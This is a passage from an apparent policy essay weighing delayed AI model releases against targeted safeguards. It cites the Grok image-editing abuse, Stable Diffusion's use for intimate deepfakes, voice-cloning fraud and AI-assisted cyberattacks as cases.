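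Others doubt that holding models back is worth debating. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read this as an admission that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools from criminals, and agreed. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimate that restricting releases can gain a few months at most. They want governments to help poorly defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. Such help would be useful whichever model an attacker has.

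They also concede that modest measures, such as testing before release, could help by giving defenders more time. Toner wants ambitious work on defences and only limited efforts to slow the spread. Both sides think a few months would be useful if defenders are ready to use them, and they disagree mainly about how much government power is worth creating to get those months.

### What waiting costs

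Delaying a release also keeps the model from people who would use it well. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's. They can also repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Hospitals can run an open model on their own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models let more firms compete in building products, though training the models remains expensive.

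Mozilla campaigns for open software, but the benefits it describes in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) are real. Some are in places with little commercial appeal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone without a signal. Mozilla also found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price.

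Most of them would survive a short delay, however. The cassava tool runs on a model small enough for a phone, and few people who worry about misuse would want to hold back a model of that size. A ban on open weights would harm the broadcaster and the farmers much more than a delay of several months for the largest models. A delay is more serious for defenders, who may need a new model immediately to find flaws in their own systems. A developer can reduce that harm by giving defenders hosted access first, but small organisations often lack the staff to use it.

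If, as in the worked example, one firm waits 12 months and a rival releases an equivalent model after three, the public loses only three months of benefits. Most of the remaining loss falls on the waiting firm, which loses customers. A delay by one firm therefore has little effect on either misuse or public benefits. If firms delay together, they prevent more misuse but also keep the benefits from the public for longer. Safeguards aimed at one kind of misuse can avoid much of this trade-off. For example, an image generator that blocks requests to undress people is still available for other uses.

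### Grok, Stable Diffusion, voices and language models

Stronger safeguards on Grok would have achieved much more than a delay. X could have launched its photo-editing feature with the block on revealing clothing that it announced 16 days later. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. If the block had worked, it would have prevented at least 180,000 of these images even if people had made the other 90% with another tool, though not all of the images showed real people who had not consented. It would also have kept many of the other images from appearing directly under the woman's own photograph.

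Grok's main competitors had much stricter rules, so no rival was about to release an equivalent feature. xAI could have prevented most of the misuse on its own. Delaying the release without adding the block would probably only have postponed the misuse. After a full year's delay, though, X would have faced the American removal rules and the new EU ban, and so a higher penalty for launching without safeguards.

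With Stable Diffusion, a short delay and a safeguard would have worked best together. Stability AI published a version trained on filtered data only three months after the first one. If it had waited and released only the filtered version, hobbyists would have had to train the model to generate nudity before they could make sexual adapters of real people. Some would have done so, but there would have been no unfiltered version to return to.

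Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available tools shape what users expect and what other people build. Events after the release of Stable Diffusion support this argument. According to an analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite, 34 services offering synthetic intimate images were attracting more than 24 million visitors in a month by September 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

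The benefit of releasing Stable Diffusion more slowly would have lasted until somebody else published an unfiltered model of similar quality, and nobody knows when that would have been. Flux, the next open-weight image generator to attract hobbyists on a comparable scale, came out two years after Stable Diffusion, but other developers had less reason to publish one while Stable Diffusion was free.

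Waiting alone would have achieved less. Researchers documented the abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data 16 months after its release, so a year's pause might have ended with the same data and the same model. Stability AI would also have had to keep the weights secure during the delay, and it had failed to do that for two weeks.

OpenAI's long delay in selling voice cloning probably prevented little fraud, because criminals could use ElevenLabs or one of its cheap competitors in the meantime. If all the hosted services had required recorded consent from early 2023, they would have stopped more casual cloning, at least until good open-weight models became available. But scammers can still hire an accomplice to play the distressed relative, so much of the fraud that the checks stopped would have happened anyway. Banks and employers would have benefited most from the extra time, because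 they could have stopped accepting a familiar voice or face as enough to authorize a payment. That rule might have saved Arup the $25 million it lost, and it works equally well against human impersonators.

The effect of releasing language models more slowly depends on the crime. Delaying open weights would hardly affect phishing, since hosted models already write convincing phishing emails. It would also have stopped few of the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, because many of the groups responsible used older open models with a new framework for controlling them.

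A delay can help more against hacking abilities that open models do not yet have. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that the lag it had measured between closed and open models could not be used to predict when open models would catch up. If the lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI found in October also applies to these advances, the defenders' head start was over by the end of November.
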